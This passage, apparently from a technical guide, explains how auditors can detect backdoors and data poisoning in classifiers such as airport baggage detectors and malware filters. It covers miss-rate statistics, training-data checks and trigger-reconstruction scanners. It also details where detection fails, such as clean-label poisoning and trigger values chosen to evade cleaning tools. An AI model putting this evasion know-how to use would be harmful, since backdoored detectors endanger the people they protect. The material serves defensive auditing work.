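The false-alarm backdoor acts far more often because nearly all bags are harmless. Each time, someone opens the bag and finds the odd arrangement of buckles. Yet ten alarms in 20,000 are easy to miss, because chance alone would make the yearly total vary by about 140 and different staff would probably handle the ten on different days. To find them, the airport would have to keep the images and look for false alarms with something in common.

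A trigger may also be less rare than the attacker intended. Wenger and colleagues tested their backdoored face-recognition models on photographs of people wearing 26 common accessories, such as hats, scarves and headbands. More than half of the accessories set off the bandana backdoor over half of the time. The accessories set off the sunglasses backdoor only 20% of the time on average, because three people in the clean training data wore ordinary glasses. In new models trained without those three people, the average rose above 50%. They point out that such accidents could make a model's owner suspicious, but they also found that an attacker can prevent many of them by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects to the training data.

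Suppose lookalikes make the airport's trigger a hundred times more common, so that one bag in 1,000 sets it off. The false-alarm backdoor would then cause about 960 extra alarms a year, far more than chance would explain, although an operator might attribute them to a change in holiday luggage. The silencing backdoor would cause about one extra miss every 11 years. The difference in visibility is much larger for a common trigger than for a rare one, because both backdoors are likely to go unnoticed when the trigger is rare.

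Deliberate use of the trigger is harder to hide in principle, because every triggered bag then contains a hazard. But if a smuggler sent three such bags in a year, misses would rise only from about five to about eight. Even if the airport learned of every miss, it would see eight or more in about 13% of years with no smuggler who knew the trigger.

### The rule of three

A larger test gives a better estimate of the ordinary miss rate. The simplest case is a test in which the model catches every hazard. If the true miss rate is p and the test contains n independent hazards, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

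(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model misses none of n test hazards, the tester can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 hazards with no misses (299 by the exact formula), and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the model misses one hazard, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 475 hazards in total to show a rate below 1%. The airport's detector missed 25 of 500, so its true miss rate is probably between about 3% and 7%.

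The number of harmless bags in the test does not affect these bounds. Of the 10,000 bags the airport tested, only the 500 with a prohibited item provide evidence about misses.

The bound applies only to hazards like those in the test. If a share q of hazards carries the trigger, the overall miss rate is

(1 − q) × ordinary miss rate + q × miss rate with the trigger

With q at one in 100,000, the backdoor raises the airport's overall miss rate from 5% to 5.0009%. No practical test could detect this change. A detector could also have a perfect record on ordinary hazards and still miss every triggered one.

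The rule of three also shows that a tester must collect 3/q hazards, or 300,000, to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. Collecting that many would take the airport 3,000 years. However, q is 1 for a smuggler who puts the trigger on every bag.

A tester who has the right trigger needs only a few hazards to expose the backdoor. A detector that ordinarily misses 5% of hazards would miss all three in a set of three typical ones by chance only once in 8,000 attempts.

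### Accuracy, F1 and mean average precision

Many test reports give a single score that mixes misses with other results. Accuracy, the share of all inputs the model gets right, is the least useful of these scores for a rare hazard. In a year at the airport, the detector's accuracy would be about 98.0%, while a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%, because it would be wrong only on the 100 bags with a prohibited item.

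F1 leaves out correct silences, but it still combines misses with false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the airport's 500 test hazards had carried the trigger, which is 2,000 times the natural share, and that the detector missed all 10.

| | No triggered hazards | 10 triggered hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 25 | 34 |
| False alarms | 190 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 97.85% | 97.76% |
| F1 | 0.815 | 0.806 |
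| Recall, all hazards | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| Recall, triggered hazards | – | 0% |

A buyer would probably accept either detector. The failure shows only in the last row, which a tester can't calculate without knowing which hazards to put in the group.

Mean average precision (mAP) understates a failure in two ways. First, it averages over classes. If a detector scores 54 on each of 80 classes and then stops detecting one of them, its mAP falls by only 0.7 points. Second, it counts detections at many confidence levels, so a box with a confidence of 0.2 can still improve the score even though it raises no alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

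The results in *ODPure* are consistent with this. A disappearance attack that succeeded 96.5% of the time lowered one detector's mAP only from 72.0 to 71.6. Another, which succeeded 99.9% of the time on a different dataset, lowered it from 54.0 to 52.4. Attacks that added false objects also had little effect, while an attack that relabelled every object reduced mAP to 0.4. *ODPure* does not make clear which pictures each score comes from. The drop to 0.4 suggests that the scores come from pictures with the trigger, since backdoored detectors normally do well on clean ones. If so, mAP hardly changed even as the attack made objects disappear. If the disappearance scores come from clean pictures, they show only that the backdoor stayed inactive without its trigger.

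A buyer should ask how many hazards the test included and how many the classifier missed at the threshold that will be used in operation.

### Recall by subgroup

Separate recall figures for each kind of hazard can reveal failures that an average hides. *Beyond PSA* (Al Barajraji, Coscarella and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the trial Ankerst and colleagues analysed, PSA caught 20.5% of all cancers at the higher cutoff but 50.9% of the most aggressive ones. Here the average understated the test's performance on the cancers that matter most, but a baggage detector's average could just as easily hide poor recall for explosives.

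Subgroup results can also reveal a backdoor's side effects, such as the lower accuracy on clean speed-limit signs in one of Gu and colleagues' detectors.

The tester can also group hazards by their surroundings, such as the type of bag, the objects next to the hazard or the X-ray machine that took the picture. This is more likely to isolate a trigger, because a trigger is usually part of the surroundings. If the detector misses 5% of knives overall but most knives next to a metal water bottle, the tester has reason to check whether the bottle is a trigger.

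But small groups give weak evidence. If 30 of the airport's 500 test hazards were explosives and the detector caught all of them, its miss rate for explosives could still be almost 10%. Checking many groups also produces false leads. Among 100 groups with no real problem, about five will look bad at the 5% significance level, so the tester needs new hazards to confirm a suspicious result. And however carefully the tester defines a subgroup, it will look normal if it contains no triggered hazards.

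### Checking a sample of silent cases

The direct remedy for partial verification is to check a random sample of the cases in which no alarm sounded. Whether this is practical depends on how common the missed hazards are. The airport's detector raises no alarm for about 980,000 bags a year, and five of them contain a prohibited item. Staff would have to search 45% of the 980,000 bags by hand to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five.

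Sampling works better for a filter that screens text or files, where hazards are more common and checking is cheaper. Suppose that a filter lets through a million messages and reviewers read a random 10,000. They find 12 harmful ones. If the reviewers themselves recognise 80% of harmful messages, the estimated number of misses is

12 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 1,500

The small count leaves a wide margin, from roughly 800 to 2,600. To estimate recall, the operator adds these misses to the confirmed hits.

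Checking only the cases that almost raised an alarm finds ordinary misses efficiently, but it can overlook a backdoor that pushes the score far below the threshold, as Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack usually did. Part of the sample should therefore come from the cases with the lowest scores.

Operators may underestimate the effect of reviewers' own misses. In the United States, laboratories must re-read at least 10% of the cervical smears they first judged normal. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most laboratories calculate sensitivities well above 95% from re-reading, while large blinded studies find about 80%. The second reader often misses the same abnormality as the first, and the laboratory cannot measure how often unless it includes slides known to be abnormal.

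Renshaw and colleagues used a different method on 51,792 smears. One person looked at each smear for 45 to 90 seconds, and another then read it fully without knowing the first result. The team counted how many of the smears found to be abnormal the quick reader had caught, and used this to correct the miss rate of the full reading. The laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in one period and 88% in the other, with individual readers between 64% and 100%. According to *Technological advances*, at least two laboratories in Wales dealt with the problem by slipping known positive slides into the pile for re-reading.

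Known positives may also keep reviewers alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that nothing was there. Far fewer than 2% of the silent cases a reviewer sees contain a target.

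Even a perfect review finds only hazards that were in the sample. If nobody used the trigger during the period, the estimate can be correct while the backdoor remains undiscovered.

### Seeding known hazards

An operator can add known hazards to the normal flow, rather than wait for real ones, and count how many raise the alarm. Airports already test human screeners this way with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few projected items must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Screeners at the airport in the study detected 88% of the projected items on average.

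The same method could test an automatic detector. An airport that sees only 100 real prohibited items a year could project 10,000 images of such items onto scans of current bags and measure recall using its own machines and threshold. This would reveal a gradual loss of performance that an old acceptance test could not.

The projected images have to be realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. By their ratings, 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun that passed through the heel of a shoe or lay openly on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose objects in a tray and 8% for items projected onto bags. A detector might also respond to traces of the editing that people do not notice. Its recall would then be higher on projected weapons than on real ones, so the airport should also measure recall on a smaller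 set of real weapons in real bags and compare the results.

Projection helps an auditor who does not know the trigger, because it adds each weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, which may happen to contain the trigger. With 10,000 projections a year, the chance that at least one uses a triggered bag is about 10%. If the airport keeps its images, it can add a weapon to a copy of all million scans from the past year. About ten of those bags would contain the trigger, but the detector would also miss about 50,000 weapons for ordinary reasons.

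Testing each bag with several weapons in turn would help to separate ordinary misses from those caused by the trigger. Suppose the airport tests each bag five times, with a different easily recognised weapon each time. If ordinary misses were independent, the detector would miss all five by chance in only about 0.3 bags per million, while the trigger would cause five misses in about nine of the ten bags containing it. These figures are calculated from the example, and the method is untested. Real misses are not independent, because a dense laptop can hide anything beneath it, so staff would have to sort through many bags whose misses had ordinary explanations. The method would also fail if the trigger worked only when it touched the weapon and the software placed the weapon elsewhere.

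To test for triggers that do not appear in the airport's own traffic, the auditor has to add them to the test images, using the trigger families in the specification. Fifty objects in five sizes and nine positions, with three kinds of weapon, make 6,750 combinations. Ten images of each makes 67,500, which is manageable on a computer but not with real bags. The auditor should also test the same weapons without the added object, and then test the most suspicious combinations physically. None of these tests will detect a trigger that is neither in the traffic nor on the auditor's list.

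## Checking the training data

An auditor with access to the training set can look for the poisoned examples themselves, not just their effects on the model. The auditor should first trace where the examples came from, then look for hazards labelled harmless, and finally search for statistical signs of poisoning. The airport's auditor doesn't have this access, but suppose the vendor grants it and the training set contains 50,000 images labelled harmless.

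### Tracing the sources

The auditor needs to know who supplied each example, when it arrived, and who or what labelled it. In malware detection, many of the files come from open feeds, to which anyone can submit. Severi and colleagues note that a security company may add a smaller set of files that its own staff have vetted. Training a good classifier takes tens to hundreds of millions of files, far too many to inspect by hand, so the auditor should concentrate on those from the open feeds.

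An auditor who knows which supplier each image came from can also leave out one supplier's images, train a model on the rest, and run it on the images left out. Unless two suppliers worked together, this model has never learned the trigger and should still recognise a gun beside it. A model trained on the poisoned images has learned to call them harmless, so it is poor at finding them.

### Hazards with a harmless label

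An attacker who relabels hazards leaves evidence that a person can see, such as a gun in an image labelled harmless. In the training data of an object detector, the evidence is a gun with no box around it, so reviewers have to search the whole image, not just the boxes.

Reviewers can find relabelled hazards by random sampling if there are enough of them. If 250 of the 50,000 images labelled harmless contained a hazard, reviewers would need to look at about 600 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 20 did, they would need to look at about 7,000. Reviewers can search more efficiently by starting with the images that the leave-one-supplier-out model scores as most dangerous.

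Labellers make mistakes, so a wrong label does not prove sabotage. Honest mistakes should mostly involve hazards that are hard to see and be spread across suppliers. Several mislabelled images from one supplier, each showing an obvious gun beside the same odd object, are much more suspicious. The auditor can then add that object to other images of guns and count how many the finished detector misses.

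### Activation clustering

Statistical methods can direct reviewers to suspicious examples that a random sample would probably miss. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network classifies clean and poisoned images as harmless for different reasons. It 	relies on harmless features in a clean image, but on the combination of a hazard and the trigger in a poisoned one. This difference should appear in the activations, the numbers the network computes internally for each input.

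The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label, and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

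The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests. The simplest compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15. Another test measures how distinct the clusters are, using the silhouette score, and treats a score above 0.10 to 0.15 as suspicious. Two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

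The third test worked best. The auditor removes a cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed examples. If the new model assigns more of them to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is probably poisoned. The ratio of examples that kept their label to examples that moved to the most common other class was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. In an alarm classifier, the test checks whether a model trained without the suspicious images labeled "harmless" would raise the alarm on them.

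At a 10% poisoning rate, the clusters separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits almost perfectly. The clusters were also easy to review. A mosaic of images from one cluster labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with a sticker. Among film reviews labelled negative, the most typical words in one small cluster were "good", "fun" and the planted trigger.

The method depends on poisoned examples being a minority of the examples with their label, and on clean examples with the same label being fairly similar. It works best when the poisoned examples are mislabeled, because the third test is useless otherwise.

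### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave every example an outlier score instead of sorting examples into groups. They also begin by training a network on the untrusted data. For each label, they take the network's internal representation R(x) of every example and subtract the average representation R̄. They then find the direction v in which the examples vary most (the top singular vector of the centred data). The score of example i is

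τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

If a poisoned group lies far from the clean examples, it stretches the data along the line between the two groups. The direction v then roughly follows that line, and the poisoned examples score highest. The auditor estimates the largest number of poisoned examples a label could contain, removes 1.5 times that many examples, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains from scratch. This always discards some clean data.

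In one test, adding mislabelled cars to a class of cats raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884. Removing the highest-scoring images often removed all the poison, and brought the error rate on triggered images to within one percentage point of a clean model's.

Tran and colleagues proved that the separation works if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the two μ are the groups' average representations, σ² is a limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the poisoned share, which must be below one half. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With 0.4%, they must be about 39σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed with a smaller gap, but the proof offers little comfort when the poisoned group is very small.

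### Results from 2026

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on small chest X-rays and everyday photographs. The X-ray backdoor was alarm-suppressing, because the poisoned images were pneumonia cases marked with a small bright square and labeled as the other class. The backdoors worked on 92% to 100% of triggered images.

| Training data | Poison in the whole set | Poison among images with the target label | Spectral AUROC | Poison caught by clustering |
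|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| Photographs | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| Photographs | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| Photographs | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

Both methods failed in the last row, where half the images with the target label were poisoned. Tamang's version of clustering ignores any cluster that makes up more than 35% of its label, which probably explains the zero. Tamang does not explain the spectral failure, but it may follow from the formula. When the two groups are the same size, the average lies midway between them, so both are equally far from it and get about the same squared scores.

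This failure matters less for an alarm classifier whose harmless class is very large, since few attackers could supply half of that class. False positives are a bigger problem in practice. In two of five training runs on clean photographs, clustering flagged at least 3% of the 50,000 images (about 1,500 and 1,700). It flagged none of the clean X-rays.

Tests can also make detection look easier than it would be in an audit. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested both methods on all 592 poisoned examples in one class but at most 3,000 clean ones, which raised the poisoned share from 10% to about 16.5%.

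For text, *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how each example would change the language model's output layer. It doesn't compare examples with one another, because clusters are unreliable when one group is tiny or there is little data. Clean examples mostly push the layer in a few directions, while poisoned ones spread the change over more. The method caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four attacks. On one dataset, though, its scores imply that more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean. All the attacks taught the model to add a malicious link to its answers, so the results may not apply to a moderation model that only learns to answer "harmless".

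### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label poisoning adds no mislabelled weapons for a reviewer to find. A supplier who wanted to hide weapons could send the airport's vendor pictures of harmless bags with the odd arrangement of buckles, all correctly labelled. The only trace is an unusual feature shared by some examples in the harmless class, which is usually the largest and the one reviewers have the least reason to check.

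| | Relabelled hazards | Clean-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the poisoned example shows | A hazard with the trigger | A harmless input with the trigger |
| Its label | Wrong | Correct |
| What a careful reviewer can find | The hazard | At most, an odd shared feature |
| A model trained without it | Raises the alarm | Correctly stays silent |

The statistical methods also have a weaker signal to detect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the researchers applied the spectral method to a class they knew was poisoned. The class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method was allowed to flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and for the best pair it found almost half.

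Newer detectors have also failed. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor that succeeded 95.7% of the time with only 20 poisoned images among 50,000. PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector designed for clean-label attacks, caught 5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 73.8% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging the same number of images at random.

Yang and colleagues tried activation clustering on their Android malware detectors after poisoning 0.1% of the harmless apps and none of the malware. The table gives the size of the smaller cluster. The software treats that cluster as poisoned if its size is below 35%.

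| Protected malware family | Harmless apps, clean model | Harmless apps, poisoned model | Malware, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 43% | 30% | 4% |
| Leadbolt | 31% | 26% | 4% |
| Tencentprotect | 32% | 44% | 4% |

The method flagged the harmless class in two of the three clean models and two of the three poisoned ones, so its results did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. It also flagged the malware class every time, although that class contained no poison. Yang and colleagues suggest that apps are too varied for the method, because both classes divide into natural groups and poison at a rate of 0.1% is hard to detect among them.

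A more general obstacle is that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows. The buckles, for example, might come from a saboteur or from a popular brand of suitcase. The paper's own detection method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

The auditor can still test whether the feature is dangerous. The first step is to list features that are common in one supplier's harmless images but rare elsewhere, especially on hazards. The auditor then adds each feature to known hazards. If the detector misses far more of these hazards than before, it is vulnerable, whether or not the supplier intended it. Without the training data, the auditor would have to guess which features to test.

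### Cleaning the data of malware detectors

Malware researchers have tested data cleaning against clean-label poisoning in more detail. Severi and colleagues added 6,000 poisoned files to about 300,000 harmless ones and tried three cleaning methods: a form of clustering, spectral signatures, and isolation forest, which picks out rare and unusual points. One trigger used rare feature values, and the other used a combination already common in harmless files. The table shows the results for the classifier made of decision trees.

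| Trigger | Cleaning method | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Triggered malware caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59% → 74% |
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 59% → 71% |
| Rare values | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59% → 99% |
| Common combination | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83% → 84% |
| Common combination | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83% → 79% |
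| Common combination | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83% → 84% |

Isolation forest removed all the poison with rare values and almost none of the other kind. For these results, the team gave it only the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poison. Spectral signatures did little in either case. That method discarded the top 15% of files, and deleting 15% at random would have removed about 900 poisoned ones.

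These results suggested that an attacker has to choose between a strong trigger and a well-hidden one, since the classifier caught 83% of malware carrying the common combination even without cleaning. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* by keeping the trigger's features fixed and changing only their values. They compared eight ways of choosing the values on two collections of Windows programs, from 2018 and 2024. They poisoned 1% of the training data and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows five of the methods, with the poison placed in harmless files that resemble malware. Success, measured without cleaning, is the share of triggered malware that a clean model would catch and the backdoored one misses.

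| Trigger values | 2018: success | 2018: poison found | 2024: success | 2024: poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Combination common in harmless files (Severi and colleagues) | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Low influence on the classifier, and found together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| High end of each feature's normal range | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
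| Typical harmless file | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

Poison found is the share of poisoned files that isolation forest flagged when set to flag 2% of all files, so figures near 2% are no better than chance. On the 2024 collection, one trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time, yet isolation forest missed about 90% of its poisoned files. An attacker can therefore hide the poison with much less loss of effectiveness than the earlier tests implied. The other two cleaning methods gave broadly similar results. Spectral signatures found 59% to 98% of the poison for the most conspicuous triggers, but less than 10% for those in the third and fourth rows.

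The attack's success also depended on which files were poisoned. When Utomo and colleagues chose harmless files at random, the success rate on the 2024 collection fell to between 3% and 17%. An auditor with limited time should therefore begin with the harmless files that most resemble malware. Ordinary accuracy stayed near 98% or 99% in both cases, so it did not reveal the poisoning.

Utomo and colleagues changed the numbers that describe each program, not the programs themselves, and tested only one type of classifier. Some of these triggers might be impossible to build into real programs, so the success rates may be too high. The low detection rates are still a good reason not to assume a training set is safe just because a cleaning tool found nothing in it.

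### When the data are unavailable

Vendors often refuse to share training data, to protect privacy or trade secrets. The auditor can ask to run the checks on the vendor's premises, or request only the labels and internal representations, which are all that the clustering step and the spectral score require. With only those, the auditor cannot look at the flagged images and has to trust that the vendor computed the representations honestly.

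If the vendor refuses this as well, the auditor should ask for provenance records. A useful record lists each example's supplier, arrival date, labeller and any later label changes, along with a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). The auditor can then pick entries at random and ask to see the matching files. The vendor cannot substitute cleaner files undetected, because their fingerprints would not match the records.

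Such records can replace the first step, tracing the sources. They can show that the vendor used no open feed, or which models to recheck if a supplier later proves dishonest. They cannot replace label review, since a relabelled image of a gun can have a perfect record. They also do not prove that the vendor trained the model on only the listed files, or on all of them.

Repeating the training under supervision would help with that last problem but not fully solve it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed procedure and still insert a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers that training uses. At the airport, the vendor is the suspected attacker, so its own records cannot show that the detector has no backdoor, and the auditor has to examine the model's parameters.

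## Scanning the model by reconstructing the trigger

The airport's auditor has the detector's parameters and some clean X-ray images, but doesn't know the trigger. A scanner examines a trained model and judges whether it contains a backdoor. Many scanners use trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, which is a search for a small change to the input that has the same effect as the trigger. The search needs the parameters because at each step it calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the model's scores. *ODPure* points out that a buyer who can use a model only through an online service cannot run such a scanner.

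### One search for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. Making an ordinary model read every traffic sign as a speed limit requires changing a large part of each picture, but if the model has a backdoor with "speed limit" as its target, changing the few pixels of the trigger is enough. The smallest change that makes the model assign every picture to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger.

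The method searches for this smallest change separately for each class t. It stamps a pattern δ onto clean pictures through a mask m, as in the formula for patch triggers given earlier, and adjusts both to minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ × |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped picture. The first term is large when the model does not assign that picture to class t. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch replaces. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the model assigns more than 99% of the stamped pictures to class t. The result is one mask size per class.

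The scanner then checks whether any mask is unusually small. It finds the median size, measures how far each class is from it, and takes the median of those distances, which is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each class gets an anomaly index:

index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as the target of a backdoor if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose seven classes need masks of 12, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 95 and the MAD is 10, which the constant scales to 14.8, so the class with 12 pixels has an index of 83/14.8, or 5.6. The other classes have indexes of about 1 or less.

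Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, the scanner found the true target but also wrongly flagged 23 others.

The recovered patch may not look like the attacker's trigger. In the traffic-sign model, the two were in the same corner and similar in size, with a mask size of 14.7 for the recovered patch and 16 for the original. In one of the face models, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered patch had a mask size of 311 and appeared elsewhere in the picture. Both patches activated the backdoor. If an airport gave its staff a picture of the recovered patch, they might therefore look for the wrong object.

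The outlier test can miss large triggers because their masks are no smaller than those of clean classes. In the traffic-sign model, this happened once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture. The test also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small masks were no longer unusual.

### Why the outlier test fails with two classes

An alarm classifier often has only two classes, "hazard" and "harmless", and the search produces only two mask sizes. Call them a and b, with a smaller than b. Their median is (a + b)/2, halfway between them, so both are (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is the median of two equal distances, which is again (b − a)/2. Both classes therefore have the index

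((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

In a two-class model, the index is the same whatever the mask sizes, unless they are equal, in which case the MAD is zero and the index is undefined. If a patch of 10 pixels can silence the alarm and causing a false alarm takes 1,000, the median is 505, both sizes are 495 away from it, and both classes score 0.67. They would also score 0.67 with masks of 499 and 501 pixels. Because the index can never reach 2, every two-class model passes the test, however obvious its backdoor. An auditor's report that Neural Cleanse found no outlier in such a model is therefore not evidence that the model is clean.

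A third class helps only a little, because the MAD is then the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes, so the verdict depends on a single comparison.

A fixed limit on mask size would avoid the outlier test, but the right limit depends on the model. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) found that larger pictures generally needed larger masks, with or without a backdoor. An auditor could set the limit by scanning clean models of the same design, but the airport has none. Comparing the two masks directly is also risky, because a patch can silence an alarm just by covering the weapon, while a patch that causes a false alarm has to look like a weapon to the model.

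### Expected transferability

Xiang and colleagues solved the problem by judging each class alone. They measured whether a change that works on one input also works on others, instead of how small the change is. The smallest change that hides a gun from a clean model is usually specific to one image, while the trigger in a backdoored model hides guns in every image.

For an alarm classifier, the procedure would be:

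1. Collect about 20 hazards on which the alarm sounds.
2. Take one of them and search for the smallest change that silences the alarm.
3. Apply that change to the other 19 and list those that also go silent.
4. Repeat the search from new random starting points, adding to the list, until four searches in a row add nothing.
5. Calculate the share of the 19 on the list, do the same for every other hazard, and average the shares.

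The average is an estimate of the expected transferability, or ET. If the lists contain 15 of the 19 other hazards on average, ET is 0.79. The formal definition is

ET = E[P(Y ∈ T(X) | X)]

where X and Y are two hazards drawn at random, and T(X) is the set of hazards that at least one of the near-smallest changes for X also silences. An ET above ½ indicates a backdoor.

The threshold of ½ comes from considering pairs of hazards. Let P_both be the probability that the changes transfer in both directions, and P_neither the probability that they transfer in neither. In the remaining pairs the change transfers one way only, and since X and Y are drawn in the same way, each direction accounts for half of these. Therefore

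ET = P_both + ½(1 − P_both − P_neither) = ½ + ½(P_both − P_neither)

ET is above ½ exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than no transfer at all. P_both should be high in a backdoored model, because the trigger is a change that works on both hazards, while P_neither should be high in a clean model. Xiang and colleagues support the claim about clean models with earlier research and with tests on 50 pairs of images for each of six clean models, but they do not prove it in general. For most pairs, a change that worked on both images had to be larger than the change either image needed by itself.

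They tested the threshold on two-class models trained on six datasets of small images. One version of the search looked for slight changes added to the pixel values, and the other looked for patches.

| Models | Search | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggered by a slight change | Slight changes | 136 of 145 |
| Backdoor triggered by a patch | Patches | 103 of 105 |
| Clean | Slight changes | 145 of 145 |
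| Clean | Patches | 131 of 145 |

The same threshold worked for every collection and network design, which is its main advantage for an auditor with no clean model for comparison. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger type would run both searches and wrongly flag 14 of the 145 clean models, or about 10%. All 14 errors came from the patch search, which is more relevant to an object a smuggler could pack. The pictures were also simpler than baggage scans, since each mostly showed a single subject.

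### Starting from real hazards

A search for a silencing trigger, like a test of a suspected one, has to use hazards. On harmless bags, the first term of the Neural Cleanse formula is near zero from the start, so the second term shrinks the mask to nothing. This shows only that the model was already silent on those bags, but it could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of a backdoor. A mixture of bags is not much better, because the airport's detector is already silent on about 93% of the bags in the acceptance test, and those would contribute almost nothing to the search. Hazards that the detector misses without any patch are equally useless.

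The search also has to allow for a trigger that hides only some hazards. Neural Cleanse in its basic form assumes that the trigger works on inputs of every class. For source-conditional backdoors, Wang, Yao and colleagues propose a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, which they tried successfully on one digit classifier. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, also search every pair. For a source class s and a target class t, they look for the smallest change v that satisfies

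share of images from s classified as t after adding v ≥ π

where π is a success rate that the auditor chooses. Some pairs need only a small change because the model tends to confuse the two classes anyway, so the method makes an allowance for ordinary confusion.

With ten classes, there are 90 pairs of source and target classes to search. An alarm has far fewer relevant pairs, because the auditor is looking only for changes from a hazard label to a harmless one. The auditor needs one search for each combination of a hazard group in the specification and a harmless label.

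Combining the groups can hide a backdoor completely. Suppose a trigger works only on a share s of the hazards, and changes do not otherwise transfer between images. A change then transfers only if both hazards in the pair belong to the affected group, so ET is about s². If the trigger hides half of the hazards, ET is about 0.25, well below the threshold of ½. ET exceeds the threshold only if the trigger hides more than about 71% of them. If 30 of the airport's 500 test hazards were explosives, a trigger that hid only explosives would give an ET of about 0.004 for all hazards combined, but close to 1 for explosives alone.

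Smaller groups provide fewer examples. Xiang and colleagues used 20 images per class in their two-class tests, and the scanners for object detectors described below use 10 to 20. The airport could find 20 explosives in its acceptance test, but a hospital may not have 20 recordings of a rare heart rhythm, and a malware analyst may have only a few programs from a new family. At an airport, projected weapons could supply missing examples if they are realistic enough.

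With few examples, the search may also find a patch that works only on those. The auditor should therefore keep some hazards out of the search and test the patch on them afterwards. A smuggler could not rely on a patch that hides all 20 hazards used in the search but only four of 20 new ones.

### Why vanishing objects mislead the search

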